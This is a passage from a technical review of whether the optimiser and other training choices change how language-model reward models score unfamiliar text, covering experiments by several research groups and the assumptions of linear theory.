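On the two image benchmarks, the differences are within the variation between runs. The large differences are on text, where the network was BERT, an early pretrained language model. Of these results, the text results are the closest to reward models. But Vasudeva and colleagues tried several learning rates for Adam and only one for SGD, and they did not match the training losses in this comparison. Poor tuning of SGD for BERT may therefore explain the large differences.

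A network trained with Adam can still rely on misleading features. In another test, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95 percent of the time. In the worst group, where the digit and photograph disagreed, a ResNet-18 trained with Adam classified 14 percent of images correctly, and one trained with SGD classified less than 1 percent correctly.

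### Why the better optimiser depends on the data

The running example shows how either optimiser could rank higher. The second feature is twice as strong as the first, and it contributes 0.8 of the training input's score of 1 under gradient descent but only 0.67 under Adam. Adam's model therefore depends less on the stronger feature and more on the weaker one, which contributes 0.33 of the score instead of 0.2. This helps Adam's model if the stronger feature is misleading, but hurts it if the weaker one is.

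Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found such a reversal in a small image-recognition network. They added a single bright pixel, whose position identified the digit, to every training picture of a handwritten digit. The network could therefore learn the digit's shape, the pixel's position or both. The researchers tested it on digits without the pixel, and on digits with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

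With SGD, the network relied almost entirely on the shape for much of its training. With Muon, it started using the pixel earlier. At the end of training, when the two features disagreed, the SGD network's answer matched the shape more often and the Muon network's matched the pixel more often. A simple classifier trained on either network's last hidden layer could recover each feature perfectly, so both networks had learned both features but differed in how much their answers depended on each.

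The researchers then varied the pixel's brightness in training. On digits without the pixel, SGD did better than Muon if the pixel had been faint, and Muon did better if it had been bright enough. They found the same reversal when only 90 or 95 percent of the training pictures had the pixel and the test digits had one in the wrong position. Adam also did worse than SGD when the pixel was faint, contrary to what Vasudeva and colleagues' results might suggest. Their experiment may correspond to the bright-pixel case, because a coloured patch that separates two classes is a strong feature.

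Dragutinović and colleagues searched over learning rates for each optimiser, but their description of this experiment doesn't say how many random seeds they used. For the brightness comparison, they used the highest accuracy that each network reached at any point in training on digits without the pixel. A developer who didn't already have such pictures could not know when to stop training, and so might not match that accuracy.

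They explain the reversal using networks with two linear layers and tiny starting weights. Suppose the training data contain two independent patterns that link inputs to outputs with strengths of 4 and 1. Under gradient descent, as in two-layer diagonal networks, the learned strength of each pattern at first grows exponentially, at a rate set by the pattern's strength in the data. If both learned strengths start at 0.001, the network has learned only 1.4 percent of the weaker pattern by the time it has learned 90 percent of the stronger one.

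Spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon without momentum, equalises the gradient's singular values, so the network learns both patterns at the same rate. It finishes learning the weaker pattern when it has learned only a quarter of the stronger one. Sign descent behaves the same way in a diagonal network, which may explain why Adam also lacks SGD's simplicity bias.

In this linear network, both methods eventually learn both patterns completely, so the difference disappears with enough training. In the digit experiment, however, the SGD network still relied more on the shape and the Muon network more on the pixel when Dragutinović and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 10.

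### Combinations missing from the training data

The optimiser can also affect how a network handles new combinations of familiar inputs. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a "routing task", in which a network maps the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed output vectors. The numbers come from seven sources, each with its own code for them, and the answers go to seven destinations. Each source and destination has its own linear layer, and one shared hidden layer connects the sources to the destinations.

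The training data covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. The network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for the other 35, but the network trained with spectral gradient descent did not, although both fitted the training data perfectly. A reward model would face a similar problem if it were trained on English answers about programming and Spanish answers about cooking, and then had to score Spanish answers about programming.

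SGD succeeded because all 14 combinations train the shared layer. A solution that represents the number 3 in the same way whatever its source improves the fit for every combination at once, so it grows exponentially faster than separate solutions for each combination. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage by making all parts of the gradient equally large. Accordingly, the hidden layer of the network trained with SGD used about four directions, one for each number, while the other network's hidden layer used many more.

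This is stronger evidence than the digit experiment, because the two networks made the same predictions on all the training data but different ones elsewhere. However, the networks had only linear layers and were trained on squared error.

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the same effect in a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. The transformer learned to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. Counting up in threes from 1, for example, gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 and so on. The training data included steps of 1, 2 and 3 upwards, and 1 and 3 downwards. The test was to count down in twos. The transformer did this almost as well as counting up in twos when trained with SGD, but it did badly with Muon and also failed with Adam and AdamW.

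But SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and next-word prediction. It also disappeared when they added either layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden representation, or the extra layers that transformers normally have between their attention layers. Reward models typically have both layer normalisation and these extra layers, and the Bradley-Terry loss is a form of cross-entropy. Even in the original setup, SGD failed to learn the task unless the first layer had a learning rate five times as high as the second.

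In a further test, AdamW updated only a few of the transformer's weights at first, then gradually included the rest. The transformer then learned to count down in twos much better, which supports the idea that the order of learning matters. But how well this worked depended heavily on the learning rate.

### Corrupted images and text

Muon looks better in larger experiments on everyday input corruption. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers and two language models with different optimisers. They tested the classifiers on images with noise, blur, bad weather or digital distortion, and the language models on text with spelling mistakes. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next word or word fragment, so lower is better.

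| Network and measure | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18: accuracy, % | 31.85 | 28.49 | 32.17 |
| ViT-S, a transformer for images: accuracy, % | 49.22 | 54.12 | 55.84 |
| GPT-2: perplexity | not tested | 39.70 | 37.89 |
| GPT-2 Medium: perplexity | not tested | 33.64 | 31.92 |

Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of the language experiments because it does not train language models effectively. On images, SGD did better than Adam on ResNet-18 but worse on the transformer. Results from older types of image network may therefore be weak evidence about reward models, which are usually transformers.

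Ruan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser and averaged results over three seeds, except for GPT-2 Medium, which had a single run. The main weakness is that they gave each optimiser the same amount of training instead of training to the same loss. They describe Muon as nearly twice as fast as Adam and SGD, so its models had probably reached a lower loss by the end. A model that predicts ordinary text better will usually predict misspelled text better too. The experiments show that Muon gives better results on corrupted inputs for the same amount of training, but not that it would do so at the same training loss.

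In a theoretical analysis in the same paper, Ruan and colleagues do compare the optimisers at equal loss, using a linear classifier for classes that fall into groups, such as breeds within the group of dogs. Each input has one feature shared by its whole group and another unique to its class. If the two features are equally strong and each group has ten classes, Adam separates the groups 11 times as strongly as it separates the classes within them. For Muon, the ratio is only 3.3. Gradient descent's ratio starts at 11 and stays above Muon's until the loss is extremely small. At equal loss, the more balanced model has a larger average margin, so it takes a larger disturbance to change its answers.

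This result fits with the routing task, even though Muon does better here and its simplified version did worse there. In both cases, equalising the gradient weakens the advantage of patterns that many training examples share. This helps a classifier tell similar breeds apart, because the breeds differ only in their unique features. It hurt in the routing task, because the pattern shared by all the combinations was the one that also held for new combinations.

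The optimiser used in pretraining may also have an effect that persists after fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues used Adam to fine-tune all their language models on three sets of instructions and responses, and the models pretrained with Muon still had lower perplexity afterwards. On one of the three sets, GPT-2's perplexity was 15.1 with Muon pretraining and 16.3 without, a modest difference compared with the variation between runs. A fair comparison of optimisers for reward models would therefore have to start every run from the same pretrained language model.

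## What has been shown to change how reward models score unfamiliar text?

Studies have shown that changing the random seed, the starting language model, or the formula for the score can change how a reward model scores unfamiliar text, even when the preference data stays the same. No published study appears to have tested the optimiser this way, although one has compared optimisers in a closely related kind of training.

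### Random seeds

A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator. In training, it typically determines the starting values of new parameters and the order of the examples. If the preference data fully determined a reward model's scores, a different seed would not change them.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with T5, an older language model from Google. They pretrained it from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each of these networks five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per size. They did this for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles accurately. (For the third task, the training data were labels on single examples instead of preferences.)

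The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out data like their training data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4 percent accuracy on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2 percent on assistant replies (0.6 points). Each model then chose the best of 16 new responses to each prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two models chose the same response.

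| Task | Parameters | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 44.7 | 69.5 |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 39.4 | 65.1 |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 40.0 | 56.7 |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 40.6 | 62.0 |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 41.3 | 57.9 |
| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 43.6 | 54.7 |

Models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on more than half of the prompts, though by chance they would have agreed on only about 6 percent. This is an example of underspecification, in which models that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as their training data behave differently on other data.

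Judging by the scores, many of these disagreements were not harmless, though some may have been, because the best two of 16 responses can be almost equally good. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above a random summary. Models with the same pretraining seed scored that choice 1.96 points above a random summary, and models with different pretraining seeds scored it 1.68 points above, about a quarter less than the model that chose it.

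As reinforcement learning changed the language model, the reward models' rankings of its responses became less similar, especially when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak. In the linear theory, the predictions of models that fit the same data also differ more as inputs become less like the training data.

The pretraining seed changed both the network's starting values and the sample of text it saw, because pretraining ended before the network had seen the whole text collection. The fine-tuning seeds are a cleaner test, because those models shared a pretrained network and a set of preference pairs. They still chose different responses on 30 to 45 percent of prompts, so randomness in fine-tuning alone can change a reward model's choices. If a reward model trained with Adam and another trained with Muon disagreed on 40 percent of best-of-16 choices, that could be no more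 than the difference between two runs with the same optimiser.

Reward models with different seeds shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained assistants using five reward models with different pretraining seeds. With three of them, the share of replies containing a list rose to about half. In the preference data, only about 8 percent of replies contained lists, and raters preferred them no more often than they rejected them. All five reward models trained to judge the accuracy of news summaries led to short summaries with few numbers. The models in each group had the same data, architecture and training recipe, any of which could have caused the shared errors. Comparing seeds cannot show whether the optimiser contributed, because it is part of the shared recipe.

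In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured disagreement among ten reward models, which they describe as independently trained, on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 response pairs. On a scale from 1 to 20, the ten scores for a typical chat response had a standard deviation of about 2. Part of this spread came from constant offsets between the models, which don't affect how each model ranks responses. The score gap between the better and worse response in a pair had a median variance across models of 1.38 for chat but only 0.01 for reasoning, where the models nearly always agreed.

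These ten models were much less independent than Eisenstein and colleagues' 25. Banerjee and colleagues first trained a whole network with one linear layer for the score. They then froze the network, added nine more linear layers and trained all ten for half a pass through the data. Each layer had 2,048 weights and the data contained tens of thousands of pairs, so the loss may well have had a single lowest point. If it did, longer training would have moved the layers towards the same weights. But with the learning rate and number of steps they used, AdamW could move each weight by only about 0.01, which is about the size of the random values that such layers usually start with. Much of the disagreement between the models therefore probably came from those starting values.

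### The base model

Developers can also choose a different base model, which is the language model they start from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" These answers are unfamiliar text because the responses in typical preference data are much longer.

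The Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma-based models did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. These results held on average over 54 versions of the questions.

These public models also differed in their preference data and training methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion on the same pairs, with the same loss, optimiser (AdamW) and learning rate. With 77,000 pairs, the difference between the two models was largest at the start and shrank over roughly the first third of training. It then stopped shrinking and was still present at the end.

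Christian and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection. More data reduced the difference, and they estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it. A third family of models, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured relationship words even more strongly than Gemma did, and still differed from the other two families after training on 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, also differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its biases too.

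The original language models already showed this difference before preference training, in the probabilities they assigned to the words when given the same questions. Christian and colleagues compared 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In every pairing, the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love", and the difference was generally larger for larger models.

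In the linear theory, gradient descent doesn't change the scores of inputs orthogonal to the training data, so a base model's preference for "love" over "freedom" might persist if few training pairs bear on it. But the bias could also come from the base model's hidden representation, which determines which unfamiliar responses resemble the training responses. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture, vocabulary and pretraining data.

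In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 base models on RewardBench. The best base models beat Llama models of similar size by 3 to 14 percent. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the differences between models, because the researchers trained every model with AdamW and searched for the best learning rate for each.

One of their comparisons kept the architecture fixed. They started one reward model from Llama-3.1-8B and another from a version of it already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The two were almost equally accurate on ordinary chat, at 93.9 and 95.3 percent respectively. On difficult chat examples they scored 53.7 and 70.8 percent, and on safety examples 64.7 and 84.9 percent. Only the starting weights differed, and they evidently mattered much more for some kinds of text than for others.

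### How the model computes its score

The clearest evidence that a training procedure can shape a reward model's extrapolation comes from Razin and colleagues' comparison of two types of reward model. Explicit reward models use the linear layer described earlier, while implicit ones use the language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability the language model gives response y after prompt x, π_ref is usually the same model before preference training, and β is a positive constant. A response has a positive score if training has made it more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training language models on preferences without a separate reward model, amounts to training an implicit reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss.

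Razin and colleagues calculated how one step of gradient descent on a training pair changes the score of a new response. They assumed that the hidden representations stay fixed. For an explicit model with step size η, the change is

η × (1 − σ(gap)) × ⟨h_new, h⁺ − h⁻⟩

where the gap is the training pair's, and h_new, h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the new, preferred and rejected responses. The new response's score rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's. The words themselves matter only through their effect on the representation.

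Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the rater preferred "yes" to "no". Suppose also that "yes" has the representation (1, 0.2) and "no" has (−1, 0.2), so the difference between them is (2, 0). If the weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1, the first step moves the weights to 0.1 × (1 − σ(0)) × (2, 0) = (0.1, 0), because σ(0) is 0.5. If "sure" has the representation (0.8, 0.5) and "nope" has (−0.9, 0.4), their scores become 0.08 and −0.09. The explicit model now scores "sure" above "nope", although it was trained on neither.

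In an implicit model, by contrast, the language model computes the probability of a single-token response (a word or word fragment) from the prompt's hidden representation and that token's own list of weights. The gap between "yes" and "no" depends only on those two tokens' weights, so training changes only those. "Sure" and "nope" therefore keep their equal starting scores however long training lasts.

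For longer responses, the change in an implicit model's score is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Pairs of identical tokens push the new response's score in the same direction as in an explicit model, but pairs of different tokens can push it in the opposite direction, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place. Training on a preferred response can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase.

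Razin and colleagues proved a theorem about the one-token case. They assumed fixed representations, single-token training responses, a small enough step size, and data that both types of model can fit. Under these assumptions, gradient descent fits the training pairs perfectly with either type. On pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50 percent, counting a tie as half correct. The explicit model eventually gets every such pair right if the max-margin direction ranks that pair correctly.

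This theorem's guarantee for explicit models relies on Soudry and colleagues' result for gradient descent, so a model trained using an optimiser with another geometry could rank some new pairs differently. Changing the optimiser wouldn't fix the failure of implicit models in this setting, because the slopes for the unseen tokens' weights are always zero. p-GD, Adam and Muon would all leave those weights unchanged, provided that the developer doesn't use weight decay.

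In a first experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that express agreement with a statement and four that express disagreement. They trained explicit and implicit reward models, starting from four small language models, to prefer agreement. Both types ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were 100 percent accurate and the implicit models about 2 percent. The implicit models did much worse than guessing because training had pushed the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction.

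The main experiments used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three seeds each. Training changed the whole network, so the hidden representations were no longer fixed. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind as training | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
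| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same kind as training | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another set of mathematics problems | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

After training on mathematics, explicit and implicit reward models did equally well on familiar problems, but on another set of problems the explicit models were almost perfect and the implicit models were close to guessing. A difference in how well they had learned the task can't easily explain this. The theory doesn't explain why the implicit models did better on mathematics and code after training on general chat, and Razin and colleagues left that question to future work.

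Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as judge them. They used a puzzle in which a correct answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are much easier to check than to find. The implicit model distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3 percent of the time on new puzzles, slightly more often than the explicit model, but it could not produce a single correct route.

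This is the closest known case of implicit bias shaping how a reward model extrapolates, because nothing in the data or the loss favours one treatment of paraphrases over another. But it doesn't involve switching optimisers. In the diagonal networks described earlier, rewriting the model had the same effect as changing the potential and left the set of possible scoring rules unchanged. Explicit and implicit reward models, however, compute their scores from different parts of the network, so the size of the difference between them is weak evidence of how much the choice of optimiser would matter.

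### Can accuracy on familiar text predict the rest?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler account in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, in which a reward model that does better on familiar text also does better on unfamiliar text. They trained three types of reward model to judge summaries of Reddit posts. One computed its score with a linear layer, and another used the logarithm of the summary's probability. The third was the implicit type that DPO trains, which also compares that probability with the starting model's. All three started from the same language model and learned from the same preferences.

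On held-out preferences, the linear layer did best and the DPO type did worst. Swamy and colleagues then used each reward model for best-of-n selection on new summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. As n increased, the ranking of the reward models came to match their ranking on held-out preferences exactly. If this were true in general, an optimiser would affect performance on unfamiliar text mainly by changing how well the reward model fits familiar text.

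The evidence for such a rule is limited. An exact match among three types of model is not very surprising, even though Swamy and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds. The new summaries were still of Reddit posts, so the shift was mild compared with going from chat to mathematics. Razin and colleagues' results contradict the rule for larger shifts, because their implicit models were worse on familiar chat but better on mathematics and code.

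The rule also concerns average quality, so it does not conflict with the disagreements among Eisenstein and colleagues' models. Two reward models can select equally good responses on average but different ones for most prompts. An experiment on optimisers would miss such differences if it measured only win rates or accuracy.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the linear layer does better because judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a model can learn to do it from fewer examples. Razin and colleagues' route puzzle is evidence against this explanation for the difference between the two types of reward model. They accept that Swamy and colleagues' idea may help to explain why language models trained by reinforcement learning often do better than those trained with DPO.

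### Optimisers in preference training

None of these experiments varied the optimiser. Swamy and colleagues write that they used the same "optimizer" throughout to rule out its influence, but by "optimizer" they mean the DPO training objective, not the rule that updates the weights.

*Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) compares optimisers in preference training. It is mainly about Soren, a new optimiser related to Muon. Muon makes all the singular values of an update equal, whereas Soren compresses them but keeps their order. The researchers used DPO to train a version of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a public set of preferences. They trained it separately with each of four optimisers: AdamW, Muon, Soren and HTMuon, another variant of Muon. The table gives percentage scores on three of the six benchmarks they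 used, and the average over all six.

| Optimiser | General knowledge (MMLU) | Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 51.1 | 45.3 | 30.9 | 57.6 |
| Muon | 55.1 | 49.6 | 31.7 | 59.6 |
| HTMuon | 55.1 | 49.5 | 31.3 | 59.4 |
| Soren | 57.2 | 49.5 | 36.3 | 61.1 |

The four optimisers produced noticeably different language models from the same preferences. On general knowledge, for example, Muon's lead over AdamW is about ten times the reported margin of error. But the limited number of test questions would alone produce margins of about that size, so the reported margins probably don't include the variation between training runs. The comparison also omits the starting model's scores, so it's unclear whether Muon improved the model more than AdamW did or AdamW damaged abilities that the model already had.

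More importantly, these benchmarks test what a language model knows and can work out, not how it scores responses. Either can change without the other, so a four-point gain on general knowledge doesn't show whether a model ranks unfamiliar answers differently. DPO trains implicit reward models, so the researchers could have calculated all four models' scores for the same unfamiliar pairs, but they reported capability benchmarks instead. That comparison would also have needed several seeds per optimiser and models that fitted the training preferences equally well.

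No published study appears to have tested whether the choice of optimiser changes how implicit or explicit reward models score unfamiliar text. The nearest evidence on text is Vasudeva and colleagues' comparison of Adam and SGD on BERT classifiers. They trained on labels instead of preferences and hardly tuned SGD, so their results are a reason to test reward models, but we can't use them to predict the outcome.

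## Which assumptions of the theory fail for language-model reward models?

Without a direct experiment, predictions about reward models have to rest on the theorems, and reward model training violates most of their conditions. Some of these violations probably weaken the optimiser's effect on how the model scores unfamiliar text, but others allow a larger effect or make it impossible to predict.

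### How developers train reward models

Developers usually train reward models with AdamW, at a very low learning rate, for one or two passes through the preference pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues, for example, trained each Bradley-Terry model for one pass, in batches of 64 pairs, at a constant learning rate between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶. They saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and kept the one that was most accurate on held-out preferences. They appear to have updated the whole language model, since 10.3 billion parameters was the largest size their computers could train. Low-rank adapters train far fewer parameters, so they would have allowed larger models.

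For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 270,000 response pairs judged by GPT-4o, 80,000 pairs from existing preference datasets, or both. One pass over the data is customary, but 8 of the 18 best models were trained for two, and a third pass rarely helped.

The table gives average scores on a new benchmark, where a reward model mostly has to pick the one correct response out of four. All the models in the table started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and were trained on the same 270,000 pairs.

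| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

In the linear theorem for squared error, the step size has no effect on the final weights. Here, varying the learning rate and the number of passes changed the score by almost 14 points, while repeated runs with the same settings differed by about one point. Some of that difference may come from how closely each model fitted its training pairs, rather than from which of several equally good fits it reached.

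The next table compares the theory's main assumptions with this practice.

| Assumption | Reward model training | Consequence for the optimiser's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, or outputs that scale as a fixed power of the parameters | Dozens of layers with attention and normalisation | Unpredictable |
| A single input number | Text | Larger |
| Features that stay fixed | Features that may move | Unpredictable |
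| Direct updates to the weights | Sometimes low-rank adapters | Little change for gradient descent, unpredictable for Adam and Muon |
| Training to zero loss or without end | One or two passes | Unpredictable |
| Consistent labels | Raters who disagree | Smaller if the developer trains few parameters |
| No weight decay | AdamW with weight decay | Almost no change |
| A learning rate that falls but never stops adding up | A constant rate, or one that reaches zero | Unpredictable |
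| Random starting weights | A pretrained language model with a new linear layer | Possibly larger, and dependent on the pretraining |

### Depth, attention and text

Gronich and Vardi's results for deep networks require that doubling every parameter always multiplies the output by the same number. Transformers violate this assumption because each layer adds its result to its input. For example, a layer with a single weight w might compute x + wx. Doubling w from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by 1.5, but doubling it again multiplies the output by 1.67. Attention, which lets each position in a text draw on other positions, also violates the assumption, because larger weights make it concentrate on fewer positions instead of scaling its output.

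Layer normalisation also stops reward models from extrapolating in a straight line, as two-layer ReLU networks do. Most language models normalise the hidden representation just before their final layer, which limits its length. The scores of a reward model built on one of them therefore can't keep rising along a line, however unusual the text, and no theorem describes how they level off under different optimisers. The components that language models add to a two-layer network may also remove a difference between optimisers, as normalisation did in the small transformer that learned to count around a circle.

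Reward models take text as input rather than a single number, but this is less of a problem, because Liang and Montúfar need a single-number input only for their formulas for the learned curves. With such an input, two networks can differ outside the range of the training data only in the slope and height of a line at each end. When the input has thousands of features, the networks' slopes can differ in every direction, and the training pairs cover only some of these directions. The choice of optimiser can therefore affect scores more for text than for a single number.

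### Does fine-tuning stay close to linear?

The linear results might still apply if fine-tuning changed the language model only slightly. The reward model would then be in the kernel regime, where its fixed features are the gradients of its output with respect to the weights, taken at the pretrained weights. It would have far more features than training pairs, so many solutions would fit the training data, and the optimiser could affect which one training reached.

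In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) call this kernel behaviour and work out when it happens. For gradient descent, the kernel is again the inner product of two texts' lists of slopes.

Adam needs a different kernel. Early in training it resembles sign descent, for which Malladi and colleagues derived

K(new, training) = ⟨slopes for the new text, signs of the slopes for the training text⟩

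In the running example, the slopes are the inputs themselves, (1, 2) for the training input and (2, −1) for the new one. Gradient descent's kernel between the two is zero, so the new score doesn't change. The sign kernel between them is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, while the sign kernel between the training input and itself is 3. The new score therefore rises a third as fast as the training score, which gives the +0.33 found earlier for Adam.

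This kernel changes if the two texts swap places, which makes it awkward to use in calculations, so Malladi and colleagues also tried a symmetric version that takes the signs of both lists. The two versions performed about equally well on most of their tasks, where the test data resembled the training data. But in the running example, the symmetric version is zero and would hide the difference between Adam and gradient descent, so it may be a poor tool for studying unfamiliar text.

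The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, and 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. A prompt turned each task into filling in a missing word. For example, a film review might end with "It was", and the model had to choose between "great" and "terrible". Fine-tuning consistently showed kernel behaviour on 8 of the 14 tasks, but the test was lenient because the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Adam and SGD finished within four percentage points of each other, but that comparison doesn't cover unfamiliar text.

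The prompt is essential for kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning shows this behaviour in very wide networks if the pretrained model can already almost solve the task. Specifically, the slope of the loss with respect to the output at the start of fine-tuning must shrink to zero as the network widens. They point out that a model with a new, randomly initialised output layer can't meet this condition.

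A standard reward model has such a layer. Before training, the differences between its scores are unrelated to which response people prefer, so a typical pair has a weight of about 0.5 in the gradient, however wide the network is. Implicit reward models also fail the condition. They start identical to the reference model, so every score is zero and every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5.

This doesn't prove that a reward model's features move, because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. However, experiments suggest that they do. When Malladi and colleagues removed the prompt and added a new output layer, the kernel method scored up to 16 percentage points below fine-tuning, on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with a prompt. This happened even though they trained the new layer before fine-tuning the rest, which should have favoured the kernel method.

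More recent evidence on linearity is mixed. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with AdamW and compared the result with its linear approximation. On a sentiment task, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions was 0.54, roughly the difference between being 95 percent sure of an answer and being 50 to 60 percent sure. They then added a penalty that pulled the weights towards their pretrained values. The strongest penalty cut the distance the weights moved by 88 percent but the distance between the two models' outputs by only 39 percent. The weakest penalty also made the weights move less, but it increased the distance between the outputs.

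How far the weights move is therefore a poor measure of linearity. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) reports that when a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was fine-tuned, its weights drifted by less than 0.011 on average in every part of the network. The paper treats this as evidence for the kernel regime, but small changes to billions of weights can together change a network's features considerably. The paper also describes its kernel theory as a guide to designing training methods, not an exact account of fine-tuning.

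Another of their measurements may matter more for reward models, which usually read the score from the last position in the text. For the output at a single position, they found that the slopes for different examples lay mostly along a few shared directions (between 1.5 and 5.2 by their measure). If a reward model's slopes are similarly concentrated, gradient descent will learn mainly along those few directions, whereas Adam and Muon may also strengthen weaker ones, so the choice of optimiser would matter more. However, the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the difference between two responses' scores, and the subtraction could remove the strongest shared directions.

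If the features change substantially during training, none of the theorems discussed here describes how the choice of optimiser affects a reward model's scores on unfamiliar text.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer resources than full fine-tuning. The developer freezes each large weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training adjusts only B and A, which together have far fewer entries than W. One of them starts with random values and the other at zero, so their product is zero and has no effect at first.

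Malladi and colleagues proved that LoRA hardly changes the kernel of gradient descent if full fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour and LoRA's rank is high enough. This kernel consists of inner products between gradients. At the start of fine-tuning, the adapter's gradient is a random projection of the full gradient, and random projections approximately preserve inner products.

They don't preserve signs, so the result doesn't carry over to Adam. Suppose we rotate the running example so that the optimiser adjusts (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₂ − w₁)/√2 instead of the weights w₁ and w₂. Gradient descent still ends at (0.2, 0.4). Adam moves the two new numbers by equal amounts, which leaves w₁ at zero, so it ends at (0, 0.5) instead of (0.333, 0.333), where it ended before the rotation. This changes the score of (2, −1) from +0.33 to −0.5.

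An adapter could therefore reverse the difference between Adam and gradient descent on some inputs. It also restricts Muon, which normally moves a weight matrix equally far in many directions. A rank-8 adapter can change the matrix in at most eight directions.

### Short training on noisy labels

Noisy labels can give a linear layer on fixed features a single best setting, but they are unlikely to do so for a whole language model. Each pair usually has only one label, and a network with billions of parameters can fit even the labels that contradict the general pattern. Disagreement among raters therefore reduces the optimiser's effect mainly when the developer trains few parameters.

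One or two passes over the training data are also too few to reach the limits that the theorems describe, so the result depends on the learning rate and the stopping point as well as the optimiser, as Malik and colleagues' scores suggest. Ahrabian and colleagues keep the most accurate saved version of a model. Two optimisers may reach their highest accuracy at different stages of training, so comparing these versions would mix the effect of geometry with that of training time.

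Weight decay matters much less. Going through 80,000 pairs once in batches of 64 takes 1,250 steps. Over that run, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, AdamW can move each weight by roughly 0.004, and a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink each weight by only about 0.04 percent. In theory, AdamW with this setting eventually keeps all weights below 10 in magnitude, but a weight that started near zero would need more than three million steps to reach that limit.

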